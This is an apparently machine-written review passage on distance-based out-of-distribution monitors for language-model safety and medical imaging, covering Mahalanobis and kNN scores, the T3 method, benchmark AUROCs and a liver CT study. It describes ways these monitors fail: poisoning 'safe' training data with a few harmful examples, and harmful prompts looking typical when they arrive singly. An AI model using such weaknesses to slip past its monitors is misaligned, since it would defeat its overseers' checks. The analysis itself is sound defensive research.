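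Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the Gaussian removed most of these false alarms. It may seem surprising that 20 examples can matter among tens of thousands, but the formula for the distance explains it. Suppose the original conversations have variance v in some direction, and Swahili shifts a conversation by s in that direction. The shift adds s²/v to the squared distance. If m Swahili examples join n others, each contributes about s² to the sum of squared deviations, so the variance rises by about (m/n)s². The shift now adds

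s² / [v + (m/n)s²]

This is less than n/m, however large s is. With n = 85,164 and m = 20, the limit is about 4,258. The real limit is lower because the Gaussian is fitted only to the safe conversations.

This limit is close to the squared distance of an ordinary conversation. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 activations in its last layer, so a conversation drawn from a Gaussian would have a squared distance of about 3,584, or a distance of about 60. Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100. If v = 1 and s = 200, a Swahili conversation initially has a squared distance of about 3,584 + 40,000, or a distance of 209. Adding the 20 examples reduces the shift's contribution to the squared distance to about 3,850 and the distance to 86, which is within the usual range.

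The same 20 examples barely change the contribution of a small shift, which falls only from 100 to 98 when s = 10. They also do not change the contribution of shifts in unrelated directions, which fits the finding that average recall stayed at 44.8%. Real Swahili conversations do not all shift by the same amount in the same direction, and the monitor still flagged 7.6% of them, well above the intended 1%.

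The correction also makes harmful conversations in Swahili harder to detect. Once the language is familiar, they lose the same part of their distance as safe ones. For the same reason, 20 harmful examples that slipped into the "safe" training data could hide a whole category of failure. Anyone who adds flagged conversations to the training data has to check them first.

The kNN distance would respond differently. With 20 Swahili conversations in the bank and k = 10, another Swahili conversation would have enough close neighbours to look typical. With k = 50, its fiftieth-nearest neighbour would still be a distant English conversation, so adding the 20 Swahili examples would make little difference.

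### Flagging prompts unlike ordinary safe text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, dispense with harmful training examples altogether. They describe safe text as a typical set and flag prompts outside it. Their method, T3, works as follows:

1. Compute normalised embeddings of a collection of safe prompts and of the new prompts, using three different text-embedding models.
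2. Draw a ball around each safe prompt that reaches its k-th nearest safe neighbour. Record whether any of these balls contains the new prompt, and how many do.
3. Draw a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts. Record whether it contains any safe prompts, and what share of them it contains.
4. Learn the usual values of these statistics from safe prompts alone, and flag new prompts whose values are unusual.

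With three embedding models, each prompt gets 12 numbers. The balls in the second step vary in size, so the method accounts for local density, as the local outlier factor does. For the last step, Ganguly and colleagues tried a mixture of Gaussians and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the safe examples.

They also tested the plain kNN and Mahalanobis distances on embeddings from one of the three models. The table gives AUROCs on some of their test sets, and the T3 results use the support vector machine as the last step. The first three sets contain toxic or hateful text, and the others contain harmful requests or prompts that test a model's safeguards.

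| Harmful text | Mahalanobis | kNN | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 72.6% | 80.3% | 99.4% |
| Davidson | 62.9% | 77.2% | 99.1% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 62.6% | 80.4% | 96.8% |
| AdvBench | 27.2% | 42.5% | 95.8% |
| HarmBench | 41.5% | 56.0% | 81.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 22.4% | 37.9% | 75.9% |
| BeaverTails | 25.2% | 22.1% | 60.8% |
| XSTest | 22.9% | 45.0% | 58.0% |

The kNN distance beat the Mahalanobis distance on 11 of the 12 toxicity and safeguard sets in the full comparison. Lack of data probably doesn't explain the difference, because about 40,000 safe texts should be enough to estimate a covariance with 1,024 coordinates. Using eight Gaussian clusters with a shared covariance didn't help either, giving AUROCs within half a point of the Mahalanobis distance on every set. Perhaps the shape of safe text is too complicated for eight ellipsoids to describe.

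Harmful requests often scored as more typical than safe prompts on both distances, possibly because the harmful requests are short and conventionally worded, while the safe prompts are varied and include many unusual ones. When this happens, a large distance is evidence that a prompt is safe rather than harmful.

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged, but their published values fit the share of harmful prompts accepted. On OR-Bench, for example, they tested 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts and report 25.17%. That matches 151 of the 600 harmful prompts, but no whole number of the 1,500 safe prompts. The large reduction in false alarms they report is therefore probably a reduction in missed harmful prompts.

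A more serious difficulty is that half of the statistics depend on which other prompts arrive at the same time. Suppose harmful prompts of one kind lie about 0.3 from each other and 0.6 from the nearest safe prompt. If many arrive together, the ball around each one has a radius of about 0.3 and contains no safe prompts, so each prompt looks anomalous. If only one arrives among hundreds of ordinary prompts, its ball needs a radius of at least 0.6 to include any neighbours, and will probably contain safe prompts from the reference collection too, so the same prompt looks much more typical.

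This dependence on the batch could explain a large part of T3's lead over the kNN distance. When Ganguly and colleagues used only the two statistics that do not depend on other new prompts, FPR95 on four test sets was between 21% and 35%, compared with between 0.1% and 1.6% when they used all four statistics. A service in which harmful prompts are rare might get results closer to the 21% to 35% range.

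### Harm or genre?

The safe texts came from datasets of instructions and questions, such as Alpaca and Dolly, while much of the toxic text came from social media posts and online comments. Even a harmless post about football differs from an instruction to summarise an article, so a score could separate these collections by genre rather than toxicity. The tests did not include harmless posts from the same sources as the toxic text, so they could not show how much of the separation came from genre.

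The same problem affects other results. T3, trained only on general safe prompts, had an AUROC of 99.8% on harmful text about human resources and 99.5% on harmful text about computer code. The tests included no harmless text on the same subjects, so these figures do not show whether T3 would also flag an ordinary question about annual leave. For the test on WildGuardMix, a dataset that labels each prompt as harmful or not, Ganguly and colleagues again took the safe half from the instruction datasets. They also counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, even if it was labelled harmless.

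T3's AUROC on toxic text was between 97.7% and 98.2% across 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful text has the same geometric features in every language. The English result was as high as the others, so unfamiliar languages cannot fully explain the high scores. But all the toxic text came from one benchmark, whose style may differ from that of the safe prompts in every language. The test also lacked harmless text in each language for comparison, and Feng and colleagues' Swahili test shows how much such a comparison can reveal.

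OR-Bench is a better test because its safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark. The safe prompts are deliberately difficult ones that language models sometimes refuse. T3, trained on 3,500 of these safe prompts, had an AUROC of 93.4%, so it can detect more than a change of source. However, at the threshold that accepted 95% of safe prompts, it also accepted about a quarter of the harmful ones, compared with 2% on OffensEval. The safe and harmful prompts in OR-Bench may also differ in style.

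The hardest test used pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred by human raters and one rejected. No method did much better than guessing. The embeddings of the two answers were nearly identical, and many of the preferred answers also contained toxic language, so they were a poor model of safe text. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that their approach works when safe and harmful text occupy separate regions and fails when they overlap.

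Genre probably explains much of the near-perfect results. Feng and colleagues controlled for it more closely in three of their test sets, where the prompts came from the same source as the training data and only the final answer was unusual. On those sets, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised recall by 4 to 11 points. The two papers use different scores and thresholds, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the smaller gains better indicate how much a distance adds when the subject and style stay the same.

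### Evidence from live systems

None of the studies described so far tested a Mahalanobis or kNN score in a live system. The EEG researchers altered stored recordings, and Feng and colleagues built their monitors for a benchmark. Ganguly and colleagues added T3 to vLLM, a program for running language models, but measured only its effect on speed. In the laboratory, with a small language model, checking the text every 20 words slowed generation by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000.

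Other researchers have designed such scores for clinical use. *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery* adds a Mahalanobis-type detector to a surgical robot. A network estimates distances inside the eye from a series of scans, and the detector identifies scans too unlike the training data for the estimate to be safe. The detector fits Gaussians to features from several layers and needs no examples of bad scans. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* proposes tracking the features of incoming radiology images with control charts, which factories use to detect when a process drifts outside its normal range.

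The evidence closest to live use comes from a liver model already in service, though it does not concern either distance. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) reviewed past routine scans from 500 patients, 100 of whom came from an external database covering 69 sites in seven countries. Three readers judged whether the model's outline of each liver needed major correction, and 18 outlines did. Common causes included an enlarged left lobe, cysts and widespread tumours. The model is meant to serve patients with these features, so a scan did not have to come from an unfamiliar source for the model to fail.

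Bennett and colleagues compared six scores, none based on distances between embeddings. The best measured how much the outlines from five versions of the network disagreed, and had an AUROC of 97% on the hospital's own scans, compared with 64% for softmax confidence. At the chosen threshold, it flagged all 13 failures among those scans but also about 46 good outlines, so about one flag in five was correct.

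Setting that threshold required another 400 scans, 52 of which a radiologist had marked as failures. Bennett and colleagues point out that finding failures by hand is slow, particularly when the model is good, and that updating the model may mean starting again. Setting a threshold on the Mahalanobis or kNN distance requires only ordinary scans, but it doesn't show how many failures the detector will catch.
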